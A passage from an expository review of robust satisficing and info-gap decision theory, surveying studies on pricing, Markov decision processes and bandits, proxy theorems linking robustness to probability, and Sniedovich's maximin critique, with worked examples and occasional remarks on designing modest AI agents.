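This is some evidence that a target is more forgiving, but the test was narrow. It used only two coefficients, which were 2 and −1 in the training data and 1.8 and −0.9 in the new environment. Both methods shrink coefficients toward zero, so this change favored them, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they designed it with this in mind.

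Results are more mixed in a study of pricing. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (Ma, Lu and Long, 2026) considers a seller who has only a rough estimate of what buyers are willing to pay. Robust satisficing and robust optimization both lead to random prices from the same family, and the paper gives a condition under which the prices are the same. When that condition doesn't hold, robust satisficing tends to sell to more buyers with low valuations. In simulations, it earned more than robust optimization when most buyers had low valuations or when the estimate was already close to the truth, and less in other cases.

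### Limited data

Robust satisficing was partly a response to the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest-ranked option to turn out worse than estimated. Long and colleagues tested it on an investment portfolio and on stocking a network of locations. They found that its solutions performed better on new data than those of the ordinary method, which optimizes as if the estimated distribution were correct.

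Li and colleagues worked out what performance the model can guarantee. If the true distribution is within a distance of ρ of the estimate, the expected loss of the chosen option is at most τ + k·ρ. They also prove that its expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss, J*, by at most

ε·J* + (2 + ε)·L·ρ,

where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. The first term is the price of tolerance, and more data does not reduce it. The second comes from errors in the estimate and shrinks as data accumulates. If the agent has to act in an environment that differs from the one that produced the data, the bound increases by (2 + ε)·L times the distance between the two.

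In the simulations with ten coefficients, robust satisficing beat the ordinary method when data was scarce, and higher tolerances did better than lower ones. The advantage faded as the sample grew. When the environment changed slightly, robust satisficing did about as well as the ordinary method or slightly worse, but when the change was large, it almost always did better.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of uncertain quantities grows. With ten, halving ρ in this analysis takes about 1,000 times as much data. *Statistical Properties of Robust Optimization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) derives bounds for both methods that avoid this problem.

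Sim, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*, extend the model to decisions that rely on a forecast. They note that good forecasts can require a lot of data. By one rule of thumb, a regression that predicts ten quantities from two predictors needs 1,090 observations, or more than 20 years of weekly records. Their method first sets a target relative to the best result the forecast predicts and finds the lowest fragility possible at that target. It then relaxes the target slightly and, among decisions whose fragility at the easier target is no higher than that minimum, looks for the one least sensitive to errors in the regression. In case studies of wine investment and product pricing, this method gave higher expected rewards at lower risk than trusting the forecast, especially when data was limited.

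Both groups recommend tightening the target as data accumulates. Li and colleagues let the tolerance shrink toward zero as the sample grows. Sim and colleagues suggest setting the target below the best estimated reward by a multiple of σ/√S, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and S is the number of observations. The gap between the target and the best estimated reward therefore shrinks to a tenth of its size with 100 times as much data.

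That makes sense if the only problem is a small sample, but an agent that followed this advice would become a maximizer as it learned. Designers who worry about a flawed proxy objective, which more data would not fix, would have to keep the tolerance from shrinking.

A newer approach measures error by a predictor's track record. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, start with any forecasting system, even one whose workings nobody understands. They compare its forecasts with actual outcomes on data held back from training and score each miss. If 90% of past misses scored below 4, about 90% of future misses should too, as long as the new cases resemble the old ones. They use this score as the distance in the fragility model, so k becomes the largest overshoot of the target per unit of score.

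When only the objective is uncertain, this lets them convert a target into a level of reliability and back. They also show that, at the matching radius, the fragility k is the rate at which the worst-case cost rises as the radius increases. In a benchmark problem, gains of 23.2% to 97.7% over two older robust methods came from the version that fixes a reliability level, so they are not evidence for satisficing in particular.

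The assumption that new cases resemble old ones may not hold if an AI agent searches for unusual plans.

### Agents that act repeatedly

An AI agent usually makes a series of decisions, and errors in its model can build up from one decision to the next. The standard framework for such decisions is a Markov decision process. In each state, the agent chooses an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state with some probability. In *Robust Satisficing MDPs*, Ruan, Zhou and colleagues (2023) consider an agent that has only estimates of these probabilities.

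The model describes a plan by how often the agent expects to be in each state and take each action there. In a consistent plan, the agent leaves a state no more often than it arrives there. If the estimated probabilities are wrong, a plan may rely on visits that will not happen. The model requires the plan to reach its target return under the estimated probabilities, then minimizes the size of these inconsistencies per unit of error in the probabilities, summed over the states. This sum is the plan's fragility, so fragility measures lost reward only indirectly.

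One of their tests used the river swim problem, in which an agent can collect a small reward downstream or swim against the current to reach a larger one. They computed plans from one set of probabilities and tested them on 1,000 distorted versions of that set. The table shows some of the results, with the median actual return calculated from the figures in Ruan and colleagues.

| Method | Setting | Predicted return | Median actual return |
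|---|---|---|---|
| Robust satisficing | Target 100% of estimated best | 58.6 | 54.2 |
| Robust satisficing | Target 90% | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Robust satisficing | Target 50% | 29.3 | 52.9 |
| Robust optimization | Radius 0.3 | 38.6 | 54.2 |
| Robust optimization | Radius 1.5 | 11.3 | 54.3 |

Ruan and colleagues emphasize that robust satisficing makes more realistic predictions than robust optimization. With a target of 90%, the median return from robust satisficing was slightly higher than predicted, whereas the return from robust optimization was far higher than predicted.

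The last column matters more for the question of ambition, because it shows that an agent with a modest target may still behave much like a maximizer. Halving the target reduced the actual return by only about 2%. The target is a minimum, and in this problem the least fragile way to reach half the best return also happened to earn nearly all of it.

Computing these plans can be slow. For a problem with 17 states and 17 actions, a leading commercial solver took about nine minutes, compared with nine seconds for the robust optimization version. A specialized algorithm cut the nine minutes to about three seconds. Problems of this size are tiny by the standards of modern AI, and the method assumes a finite number of states.

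*Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2023) presents RoBOS, an algorithm for agents that have to learn rewards by trial and error when each trial uses a lot of resources. RoBOS keeps a statistical model of the reward from each action in each situation, calculates the fragility of every action using optimistic estimates of the rewards, and takes the least fragile action. The optimistic estimates lead it to try actions for which it has little data.

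"Robust Bayesian Satisficing" measures success by lenient regret, the total amount by which the agent's expected rewards fall short of the target. No algorithm can keep this regret low if the situation can differ from the estimate without limit. The paper proves that the regret of its algorithm, RoBOS, grows more slowly than the number of rounds, apart from a term proportional to the total error in the estimates it was given.

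One experiment simulated insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes. The aim was to keep blood glucose within 10 mg/dl of 112.5 mg/dl, even though the patients misjudged how much carbohydrate they had eaten. An algorithm using distributionally robust optimization did better than RoBOS when it was given the exact size of these errors, but worse when the size it was given was too large or too small.

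In a 2025 paper, the same group found a similar pattern when an adversary could alter the agent's chosen action. They compared the fragility rule with the rule that maximizes the radius within which the target still holds. In a synthetic test where the target was always attainable, the radius rule consistently reached it, while the fragility rule sometimes fell short. Under stronger attacks, when no action could guarantee the target, Saday and colleagues found that the fragility rule performed better. In their insulin simulation, the carbohydrate errors were typically about the amount in two slices of bread, and none of the algorithms learned to meet the target reliably.

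Plain satisficing can let an agent stop searching, which might appeal to designers of limited agents. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. If those averages never change and at least one exceeds the target, the agent can keep its total shortfall below a fixed amount, however long it runs. But Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, prove that even one change at an unknown time generally removes this guarantee. The total shortfall must then grow with the logarithm of the running time, because the agent has to keep watching for its chosen option to become unacceptable. The fixed limit returns if some option is always good enough and no acceptable option ever becomes unacceptable.

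*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) extends this work to agents with limited resources. In each round, the algorithm runs a learning procedure to find a candidate policy, tries that policy a set number of times, and then keeps using it until a statistical test ends the round. Only the budget limits the agent's resource use. Satisficing regret counts only shortfalls in reward, so two policies that reach the target within the budget have the same score, even if one uses far more resources.

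## Is robustness a reason to choose, or a stand-in for probability?

Info-gap theory and the fragility model rank plans by how well they withstand error, but a ranking does not show that anyone ought to choose the top plan. Schwartz and colleagues argue that people often ought to choose the most robust plan, however intelligent they are. On the rival view, robustness matters only because robust plans are more likely to succeed, so it is a stand-in for a probability that nobody can calculate.

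### A norm for ideal reasoners

Decision researchers distinguish normative accounts, which set the standard for a good decision, from prescriptive accounts, which advise people who cannot meet that standard. Schwartz and colleagues read Simon's satisficing as prescriptive because it allows for people's cognitive limits. They claim that robust satisficing is normative when no amount of effort would produce meaningful probabilities, and only prescriptive when the effort would produce them but isn't worth making.

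In Schwartz and colleagues' college example, a student who loves field biology is choosing between Brown and Swarthmore. The usual method is to score each college on everything that matters to her, weight the scores and add them up. She could attach a probability to each score, but Schwartz and colleagues doubt that the numbers would mean anything. They suggest asking how much could change at each college before it stopped being acceptable. Suppose Brown has three biologists in her field and Swarthmore has one. If a professor leaves Brown, she can work with another. Brown also has strong programs in music and molecular biology, in case her interests change. More could therefore change before Brown stopped being acceptable, and she can see this without judging how likely any of the changes is.

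Schwartz and colleagues' second example is an investor saving for retirement. The investor could ask which strategy has the highest expected value, or how each one trades risk against return. If the goal is to have $1 million at retirement, the investor could instead ask which strategy will produce it under the widest range of conditions. Schwartz and colleagues think this may be the right question even for an investor who knows something about the odds.

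The college example relies on unstated assumptions about probability. Suppose Brown's three biologists are negotiating a move together to another university, while Swarthmore's one biologist has no wish to leave. Brown can still withstand losing more professors than Swarthmore can, but this no longer seems a good reason to choose it. The original comparison is persuasive because readers assume that each professor is about as likely to leave as any other, and that they won't all leave together. Schwartz and colleagues themselves describe the student's goal as finding a school that is "likely to be satisfactory".

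### Putting robustness into the utility function

Schwartz and colleagues reject the objection that an investor who values confidence should count it as part of utility and maximize the total. They argue that utility measures outcomes, while confidence is an assessment made before the outcome: "you can deposit cash in the bank, but not confidence". They accept that people often include a measure of risk, such as variance, in a utility function, but the variance is also an estimate and may be wrong. They would therefore set a target for the expanded utility function and choose the option that still reaches it under the largest error.

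This seems to invite an endless series of corrections, since the robustness analysis could contain errors too. Schwartz and colleagues say that one round is enough, provided the analyst is willing to judge what is known and what isn't. That is reasonable, but a maximizer who has expressed their doubts as probabilities can also stop there on the same grounds.

If the investor cares only about reaching $1 million, the critic also has the simpler option of assigning a utility of 1 to every outcome that reaches it and 0 to every other outcome. Expected utility is then the probability of reaching $1 million, so the investor should maximize that probability. The robust satisficer gives different advice only if the strategy that works under the widest range of conditions can differ from the one most likely to work.

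### When greater robustness means a better chance

Ben-Haim has proved several results, called proxy theorems, that give conditions under which a more robust plan is always at least as likely to meet the target as a less robust one. An agent that knows these conditions hold can find the plan with the best chance of success without knowing what that chance is.

Ben-Haim proves the theorem first for linear models. Let e be a plan's estimated value, v its true value, s its sensitivity and r the target. The plan's robustness is ĥ = (e − r)/s. Now measure the plan's actual error in units of its own sensitivity:

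z = (v − e)/s.

The plan succeeds if v is at least r. Subtracting e from both sides and dividing by s shows that this happens exactly when z ≥ −ĥ. If z has the same probability distribution for every plan, a plan with a larger ĥ is at least as likely to succeed as one with a smaller ĥ.

The condition that z has the same distribution for every plan is called standardization. The agent does not need to know that distribution. The proof also assumes that the requirement is one-sided, such as "at least 60", and that each plan has some robustness.

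This example uses plans A, B and C again, with a target of 60. The third column of the table assumes that errors follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation equals each plan's sensitivity. The last column assumes that plan A's errors are only half that size.

| Plan | Robustness at target 60 | Chance of success if standardization holds | Chance if A's errors are half as large |
|---|---|---|---|
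| A | 1.00 | 84% | 98% |
| B | 1.33 | 91% | 91% |
| C | 0 | 50% | 50% |

A differently shaped distribution would change the figures in the third column but not their order. In the last column, the most robust plan is no longer the most likely to succeed, because the sensitivity of 40 overstates how much plan A's result tends to differ from its estimate.

Standardization is therefore a claim about probabilities. In this example, it implies that plan A is as likely to fall 40 below its estimate as plan B is to fall 15 below. Knowing this takes much less information than knowing a full distribution, but an agent with no idea which error is more likely has no reason to believe it. Ben-Haim acknowledges that the theorem applies only if the info-gap model contains enough information about how much the errors vary.

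The shape of U(h) also determined whether a mixture or the steadier asset alone was more robust in the earlier example of two assets with equal estimated returns. If the errors are independent and normal, the mixture is more likely to reach any target below the estimated return. An analyst who chose the shape under which the steadier asset is more robust would therefore pick the investment less likely to reach the target.

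### One shared source of error

A second theorem applies when all the plans depend on the same uncertain number and all get worse as it moves in the same direction. It doesn't require linearity or standardization. Ben-Haim's *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* illustrates it with a foraging animal.

Suppose the animal has an hour left to feed. Its current site yields energy at a known rate of 1 unit per hour, and another site yields an estimated 1.1. If it moves after 0.1 hours, it can expect 1.09 units in total, and if it moves after 0.4 hours, 1.06. It needs 0.95 to survive the night. Moving early provides enough if the new site's true rate is at least 0.944, and moving later provides enough if the rate is at least 0.917. So moving later works whenever moving early does, and also in some cases when moving early fails. (Staying for the whole hour would be safer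 still, because it yields 1 unit for certain.)

The general proof has the same form. Each plan succeeds unless the uncertain number passes some breaking point, and the more robust plan's breaking point is farther away. The more robust plan therefore succeeds whenever the other does, so it is at least as likely to succeed under any probability distribution.

Here, if survival is all that matters, the animal has a reason to prefer the robust plan, and that reason doesn't depend on probability. But the result holds only if the plans share a source of error. When an AI agent chooses between very different plans, the sources of error often differ. One plan might fail because of a faulty sensor and another because people respond unexpectedly, so each may succeed in some cases where the other fails.

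Ben-Haim also offers a more general condition, called coherence, and proves that it is necessary and sufficient when the result depends on one uncertain number. He describes it as a weak overlap between the information in the info-gap model and the information in the true probability distribution. Formally, it requires that one plan have the higher probability of success and that the same plan be favored by a comparison of the plans' breaking points with the edges of the sets U(h). Ben-Haim's lemmas show that this comparison favors a plan exactly when that plan is more robust. Coherence therefore amounts to the same plan ranking first on both robustness and probability of success, which is what the theorem was supposed to establish. The special cases, standardization and a shared source of error, are more informative.

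### Requirements with two sides

The proxy theorems usually fail when a result must be neither too high nor too low. Suppose a dose of insulin has to keep a patient's blood glucose within 10 mg/dl of a goal. The first dose is estimated to bring glucose exactly to the goal and has a sensitivity of 10, so its robustness is 1. The second is estimated to leave glucose 6 mg/dl above the goal, which is 4 below the upper limit, and has a sensitivity of 5, so its robustness is 0.8. If the errors are normal, with standard deviations equal to the sensitivities, the second dose succeeds about 79% of the time and the first about 68%, even though the first is more robust.

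Standardization holds in this example, but robustness depends only on the nearer limit, while the probability of success depends on both. The first dose can easily miss in either direction, whereas the second almost never leaves glucose too low. Ben-Haim adds that improving the odds on one side tends to worsen them on the other. He advises analysts to decide which kind of miss matters more and set a requirement on that side only.

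A similar problem arises when a plan must meet several requirements, and designers might try to restrain an agent by imposing several. Suppose an agent must paint a car and stay within a budget. One plan has a robustness of 1 on both requirements, and another has 0.9 on painting and 5 on the budget. In info-gap theory, a plan's overall robustness is the smaller of its two figures, so the first plan ranks higher. But if the errors are normal and independent, the first plan meets both requirements about 71% of the time and the second about 82%. A designer who adds a requirement to limit side effects may therefore lose the assurance that the most robust plan is the most likely to succeed.

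### A dilemma for the defender

If a proxy theorem holds, the probability of success explains why the robust plan is better, and robustness is only a convenient way to find that plan. If no such theorem holds, the robust plan may be more likely to fail, and anyone who recommends it needs a reason other than its probability of success.

A defender could accept that robustness is a stand-in for probability and say that a stand-in is valuable when probabilities are unavailable. But the agent still needs a reason to think the theorem's conditions hold. Ben-Haim suggests that experience can supply one. Agents whose info-gap models are coherent with the true probabilities survive more often, so evolution or trial and error can favor such models even if the agents never know why. This may work for animals that make the same choice every day, but it offers little help to an agent considering a plan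 that nobody has tried. An agent with a long record of similar choices could use that record to estimate the probabilities directly.

Accepting the first half is also awkward for anyone who wants a modest agent. An agent that maximizes its probability of success is like the car-painting agent, which could use any amount of resources to become slightly surer that the car is pink. A robust satisficer would rank that agent's plans the same way wherever a proxy theorem applies to them.

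If the theorem fails, the defender could appeal to the value of a guarantee. At a target of 60, plan B's guarantee covers larger errors than plan A's, but plan A may still reach 60 in many cases that its guarantee does not cover. Ben-Haim accepts that each plan may succeed where the other fails, and that robustness then does not show which is more likely to succeed. Someone who prefers plan B for its guarantee must care more about what a plan is certain to withstand than about all the cases in which it would work. An engineer certifying a bridge might have this attitude to risk, but other rational people need not share it.

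### Using sets of probabilities

So far, the agent has either had probabilities or lacked them. It could also use every probability distribution that the evidence allows. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) describes several rules for doing so, and illustrates the approach with a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. Suppose an agent can choose one of three bets on this coin.

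| Bet | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 10 | 0 | 2.8 to 7 |
| Tails | 0 | 10 | 3 to 7.2 |
| Sure thing | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Γ-maximin chooses the bet whose lowest expected payoff across the distributions is highest, which here is the sure thing. E-admissibility permits any bet that has the highest expected payoff under at least one distribution. It permits the other two bets but not the sure thing, because under every distribution at least one of those two has an expected payoff of 5 or more. Maximality rejects a bet only if some other bet is better under every distribution, so it permits all three.

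These rules do not need a target, but two of them leave the choice open and the third considers only the worst distribution. A robust satisficer who needs an expected payoff of 4 would choose the sure thing, which cannot fall short. One who needs 4.5 would have to bet on heads or tails, choosing whichever bet would still meet that target with the larger error in the estimated chance of heads.

*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* restates info-gap theory in terms of sets of probabilities. It proves that, under mild conditions, the info-gap solution is the same as the worst-case rule's at the corresponding horizon of uncertainty, and that maximality always permits the info-gap solution.

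The main difference is that someone who uses a set of probabilities has to say how large the set is. When the evidence supports a range, this requirement is an advantage. If errors above 1 are impossible, a plan that can withstand an error of 4 is no safer than one that can withstand an error of 2, and the agent can choose between them on other grounds. When nobody can defend a range, the set may have to include almost every distribution, so maximality would rule out very little. The designers of the electricity-grid agent seem closer to the second situation.

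### Does robustness depend on hidden probabilities?

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine robust satisficing as a rule for decisions whose effects may last for centuries. They focus on Robust Decision Making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation in which analysts simulate how policies would perform in many possible futures. In one application, analysts compared carbon taxes, subsidies for energy-efficient technology and a combination of the two under 1,611 sets of assumptions representing the plausible futures.

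Mogensen and Thorstad attribute the appeal of robustness to a worry about acting on a best guess, since a policy that looks best under one plausible probability distribution may be disastrous under others that the evidence does not exclude. They think this worry also counts against decision rules that use sets of distributions. E-admissibility permits a policy that is best under one distribution even if it is terrible under all the others, and Γ-maximin judges each policy only by the distribution that gives it the lowest expected utility.

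The complaint seems to be that a policy does badly on more of the distributions than it does well on. But a set can contain infinitely many distributions, so "more" has no meaning until someone assigns weights to them. If the weights are probabilities, the agent has a single overall probability. Suppose three experts put the chance of a flood at 10%, 30% and 80%, and the agent considers each equally likely to be right. The agent's overall probability of a flood is then 40%, and it can go back to maximizing expected utility.

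One possible answer, from Mogensen and Thorstad, is that the weights are probabilities only if exactly one distribution in the set is correct. On one view, when evidence is thin, no single distribution is correct and an agent should hold the whole set. The weights would then measure how much of the set supports a policy, rather than how likely anything is.

Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this answer will persuade. Supporters of robust methods often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that one distribution is correct and we don't know which. They also can't use this answer when analysts count possible futures instead of distributions, because exactly one future will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad think the charge of hidden probabilities is harder to rebut in that case, which is more common in Robust Decision Making.

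They set info-gap theory aside, and their charge does not apply to it directly, because the theory never involves counting or weighing the members of U(h). But a version of the charge applies to the sensitivities. Setting an error of 40 in plan A against an error of 15 in plan B requires some reason to treat them as comparable, and the obvious reason is that they are about equally likely. In most info-gap analyses the uncertain quantity is also a fact about the world with one true value, such as the load on a beam, so the answer about holding the whole set is usually unavailable here too.

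### Why settle for a satisfactory result?

Mogensen and Thorstad's second challenge is that someone can value robustness without satisficing. In 1966, the management theorist Martin Starr proposed a rule that does this: choose the option that is optimal under the largest share of the possible probability distributions. Simon's case for satisficing doesn't help to choose between Starr's rule and robust satisficing, because it concerns when to stop searching for options, and here all the options are already known.

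Info-gap theory has a similar problem. An agent that values robustness can still choose as a maximizer would if its target is to beat its alternatives by some margin. Modest choices come from the fixed target rather than from valuing robustness, so the fixed target needs its own justification.

Mogensen and Thorstad turn to voting theory for a reason to prefer robust satisficing to Starr's rule. Starr's rule resembles an election in which each probability distribution votes for its favorite policy, while robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which each distribution votes for every policy it finds acceptable. Suppose that under Starr's rule a policy combining taxes and subsidies gets 60% of the votes and a policy of taxes alone gets 40%. If someone divides the combined policy into two versions with slightly different subsidies, its votes may split 30–30, and the taxes-only policy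 will win. Under approval voting, the division makes little difference, because most distributions that accept one version will accept the other. This matters because how people divide a plan into options is largely arbitrary.

The argument works only if the standard for an acceptable result stays fixed when the options change. Robust Decision Making usually measures regret, the gap between a policy's result and the best available result, so its standard can shift. Mogensen and Thorstad think analysts should use a fixed threshold instead. They add that such a threshold suits avoiding catastrophes, since an outcome that destroyed humanity would be catastrophic even if no alternative were better.

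The operations research models have the same weakness when their targets depend on the best available option, and info-gap theory would too. Suppose an info-gap agent's target is 60% of the highest estimated value available. If it has only plans B and C, the target is 48, and the agent chooses plan C because it is more robust, at 2.4 against about 2.1. If the agent then discovers plan A, the target rises to 60 and the agent switches to plan B. Discovering plan A has made the agent bolder, even though it rejected that plan. This could not happen with a fixed target.

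Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that vote-splitting is a strong reason to prefer robust satisficing with a fixed threshold to Starr's rule. But they point out that many other voting systems exist, and some that need no threshold may be better than both. They regard this as the strongest obstacle to justifying the combination of robustness and satisficing. Overall, they tentatively judge that both challenges may be answerable, but only if supporters change how they usually present robust satisficing.

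### Robust satisficing as a rule of thumb

A more modest defense would give up the claim that robust satisficing is a standard for ideal reasoners. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* argues that methods for deep uncertainty are best understood as heuristics, or practical shortcuts, for institutions. It gives the example of planners deciding how high to build London's flood defenses for the next century when climate models could not reliably predict local conditions.

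The paper lists three general reasons for using heuristics. Heuristics save effort, they suit minds that cannot carry out more complex methods, and they are sometimes more accurate because complex methods can fit random patterns in past data. The first two reasons weaken as an agent becomes more capable. The third does not depend on limited ability, so it could still apply to an advanced AI if the heuristic performs well in the situations where the agent uses it.

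Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody has this evidence for long-term policy, because the results of the decisions are not yet known. They also mention, without endorsing it, the idea that options which do acceptably well in every scenario people have considered may be more likely to avoid catastrophe in the ones they have missed. That would be valuable in an AI agent whose designers cannot list all the ways it might fail. But it is a claim about how often robust plans work in unforeseen scenarios, so it needs evidence from agents that have faced such scenarios.

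## Is info-gap robustness only a worst-case analysis around a guess?

An info-gap analysis starts from the nominal model and considers larger and larger departures from it, so its advice could be misleading if that model is badly wrong. Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has made this objection most forcefully. In 2006 he began campaigning to stop the theory's spread in Australia, where many ecologists had adopted it. He argues that robust satisficing is an old rule under a new name, and that it cannot handle the severe uncertainty for which Ben-Haim designed it.

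### A maximin rule with an unusual payoff

In his 2006 book, Ben-Haim called info-gap theory "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Sniedovich replied in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007) with a proof that the theory's robustness model is a case of maximin.

Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald formulated in the 1940s, works like a game against Nature. The decision-maker picks an option d, and Nature then picks whichever state s makes the payoff f lowest:

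max over d of [ min over s in S(d) of f(d, s) ]

S(d) is the set of states Nature can choose from, and it may depend on d. In Sniedovich's version of the game, the decision-maker chooses a plan q and a horizon h, and Nature picks a state u from U(h). The payoff is h if the plan meets its target in that state and zero otherwise.

The worst payoff is h if the plan meets its target in every state in U(h), and zero otherwise. The decision-maker therefore does best by naming the largest horizon at which the plan always meets its target, which is the plan's robustness. Choosing the best pair of plan and horizon thus means choosing the most robust plan.

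Plan B from the earlier example has an estimated value of 80 and a sensitivity of 15, and the target is 60. If the decision-maker names a horizon of 1, the plan's value can fall to 65, which still meets the target, so the payoff is 1. At a horizon of 1.5 the value can fall to 57.5, which misses the target, so the payoff is zero. The best horizon to name is 1.33 for plan B, 1 for plan A and 0 for plan C, so maximin and info-gap theory both select plan B.

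Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, adds that the model is equivalent to the radius of stability, a measure that dates from about 1960. Engineers and mathematicians use it to find how far a system's parameters can move from their nominal values before the system might become unstable. It is the radius of the largest ball around the nominal values in which every point is stable. If "stable" means "meets the target", this is info-gap robustness. The beam that could bear an extra 500 newtons per meter has a radius of stability of 500 around its nominal load.

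Ben-Haim maintains that the rules differ because they require different knowledge. To minimize the worst loss, an analyst has to know the largest error the model could contain. A robust satisficer only has to know what result would be acceptable. Ben-Haim adds that people usually know least about extremes, so a rule built on a supposed worst case depends on the weakest part of their evidence. To be safe, they could allow for everything consistent with the laws of science, but the resulting policy might be too conservative to be useful.

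He also points out that the rules can lead to different choices from the same information. If the error in the three-plan example cannot exceed 1 unit, plan B has the best worst case, but a robust satisficer who needs 80 chooses plan A, because any adverse error would put plan B below that target.

Sniedovich thinks this comparison is beside the point. On his website, the Info-Gap Center, he notes that two quadratic functions can have different values and still both be quadratic. To prove that info-gap robustness is not a maximin model, Ben-Haim would have to show that it differs from every maximin model, but he compares it with only one. Sniedovich also rejects the argument that maximin cannot handle unbounded uncertainty, because a function such as sin(x)·cos(y) has a lowest value even though x and y can be any numbers.

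The proof is correct, but the payoff it uses is the horizon of uncertainty, h, which is not an outcome anyone receives. For any given h, the analysis looks for the worst state in U(h), as Sniedovich says. Because h has no upper limit, the analysis also never has to assume a worst state overall, as Ben-Haim says.

Being a case of maximin also doesn't make a rule bad. If only one state of Nature is possible, maximin picks the option with the highest payoff, and that payoff could be an expected utility. Expected-utility maximization is therefore also a case of maximin in this formal sense, and hardly anyone would count that against it. Sniedovich's proof refutes the claim that info-gap theory is radically new, but it doesn't settle whether people should use the theory.

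### Beyond the first failure

Sniedovich objects that info-gap theory applies maximin only to the neighborhood of a single estimate, and he supports this objection with an invariance theorem. He says that using maximin is not itself the flaw.

Let U be the set of all states that could occur, and let ĥ be the robustness of the most robust plan. By the theorem, if U contains every state in U(ĥ + ε), for some ε above zero, then ĥ does not depend on what else U contains. The proof relies on the sets being nested. Just beyond ĥ, each plan's set contains a state in which the plan misses its target. Every larger set contains that state too, so no plan can pass the test again at a larger horizon.

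In the three-plan example, the highest robustness at a target of 60 is 1.33 whether the largest possible error is 1.5 or 1,500. Sniedovich calls the unexamined region of larger errors "No Man's Land" and concludes that the theory does not account for the severity of the uncertainty.

Suppose an analyst estimates that a number is 0, but it could be anywhere from −100 to 100. Plan X misses its target only if the number is between 1 and 2 away from zero. Plan Y meets its target only if the number is at most 1.5 away from zero. Y's robustness is 1.5 and X's is 1, so a robust satisficer chooses Y. But X succeeds over 99% of the range and Y over only 1.5% of it. Y is a reasonable choice if the estimate is very accurate, but a terrible one if it is a wild guess.

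This reversal depends on plan X failing at moderate errors and recovering at larger ones. It cannot happen when all the plans depend on one uncertain number and get steadily worse as that number moves in one direction. The foraging animal in the previous section is an example, since moving later provided enough food whenever moving early did. Raising the new site's estimated rate from 1.1 to 1.5 would make both options more robust, but moving later would still rank higher. So the objection applies to the rankings in only some info-gap analyses.

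### Two assets and a choice of guesses

When several numbers are uncertain, the estimate can determine the choice even in a simple linear model. Sniedovich adapts an example from Ben-Haim's book, in which an investor divides a budget between two assets and needs a return of 10. Let d be the share in the first asset, and let e₁ and e₂ be the estimated returns. U(h) contains every pair of returns within a straight-line distance h of the estimated pair. The worst return at horizon h is then

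d·e₁ + (1 − d)·e₂ − h·√(d² + (1 − d)²).

Setting this equal to 10 and solving for h gives the robustness:

[d·e₁ + (1 − d)·e₂ − 10] / √(d² + (1 − d)²).

If neither estimate is below 10 and at least one is above it, the most robust share is

d = (e₁ − 10) / (e₁ + e₂ − 20).

| Estimated returns | Most robust share in the first asset | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| (16, 14) | 3/5 | 7.21 |
| (20, 20) | 1/2 | 14.14 |
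| (20, 10) | 1 | 10 |
| (10, 20) | 0 | 10 |

Sniedovich works out the cases in the first two rows and asks why, under severe uncertainty, anyone should prefer the answer from one guess to the answer from the other. He also plots the best share to put in the first asset as the estimated returns move from (10, 20) to (20, 10), always adding up to 30. That share rises steadily from 0 to 100%.

No mixture can have a robustness greater than the distance from the estimate to the point (10, 10), because if both assets returned slightly less than 10, every mixture would miss the target of 10. The best mixture reaches that limit. For an estimate of (16, 14) the distance is √(6² + 4²), or 7.21, and for (20, 20) it is √(10² + 10²), or 14.14. An investor could therefore nearly double the robustness of the best portfolio by making a more optimistic guess, without learning anything about the assets.

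The change in advice between those two guesses matters less than the change in the figures. If the estimate is (20, 20), putting 3/5 in the first asset has a robustness of 13.87, only 2% below the best. If the estimate is (10, 20), though, the same mixture has a robustness of 5.55, compared with 10 for buying only the second asset.

Because robustness is calculated from the estimate, choosing by it is still subject to the optimizer's curse. Suppose three plans are all truly worth 60, the target is 50, and each plan has a sensitivity of 10. Calculated from the true values, each plan's robustness is 1. If the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10, the highest of the three will on average be about 8.5 too high. The plan with that estimate will look the most robust, with an average robustness of about 1.85 instead of 1, and choosing by robustness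 does not correct the overestimate.

### A good estimate or severe uncertainty

Sniedovich argues that defenders of info-gap theory face a dilemma. If solid data or long experience supports the estimate, an info-gap analysis may support sound advice, but the uncertainty is not severe. If the estimate is poor, robustness near it is little evidence of how a plan will actually perform. In *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2008), Sniedovich says he takes this idea of severe uncertainty from Ben-Haim, who allows that the estimate may be a wild guess.

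Ben-Haim denies that the analysis is local. In his 2007 answers to common questions, quoted in Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), he pointed out that the sets U(h) usually expand without limit. Sniedovich replies that the expansion makes no difference once every plan has failed.

Ben-Haim gave a fuller answer in his 2012 paper on risk analysis, where he calls Sniedovich's discussion "tendentious". He argues that every theory of robustness starts with the analyst's models and assesses how much error they can tolerate. The analyst should have confidence in a plan with small robustness only if the models are nearly right, but can be confident in a plan with large robustness over a wide range of errors. The analyst must judge whether a given robustness counts as large.

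This reply correctly describes what the guarantee covers, but it relies heavily on the analyst's judgment. A robustness of 7.21 is ample if the returns are unlikely to be more than 5 away from the estimate, and negligible if they could easily be 500 away. The investor can rank portfolios without knowing which is true, but needs some idea of the error's likely size to trust the top one. Ben-Haim designed the theory for people who lack that information.

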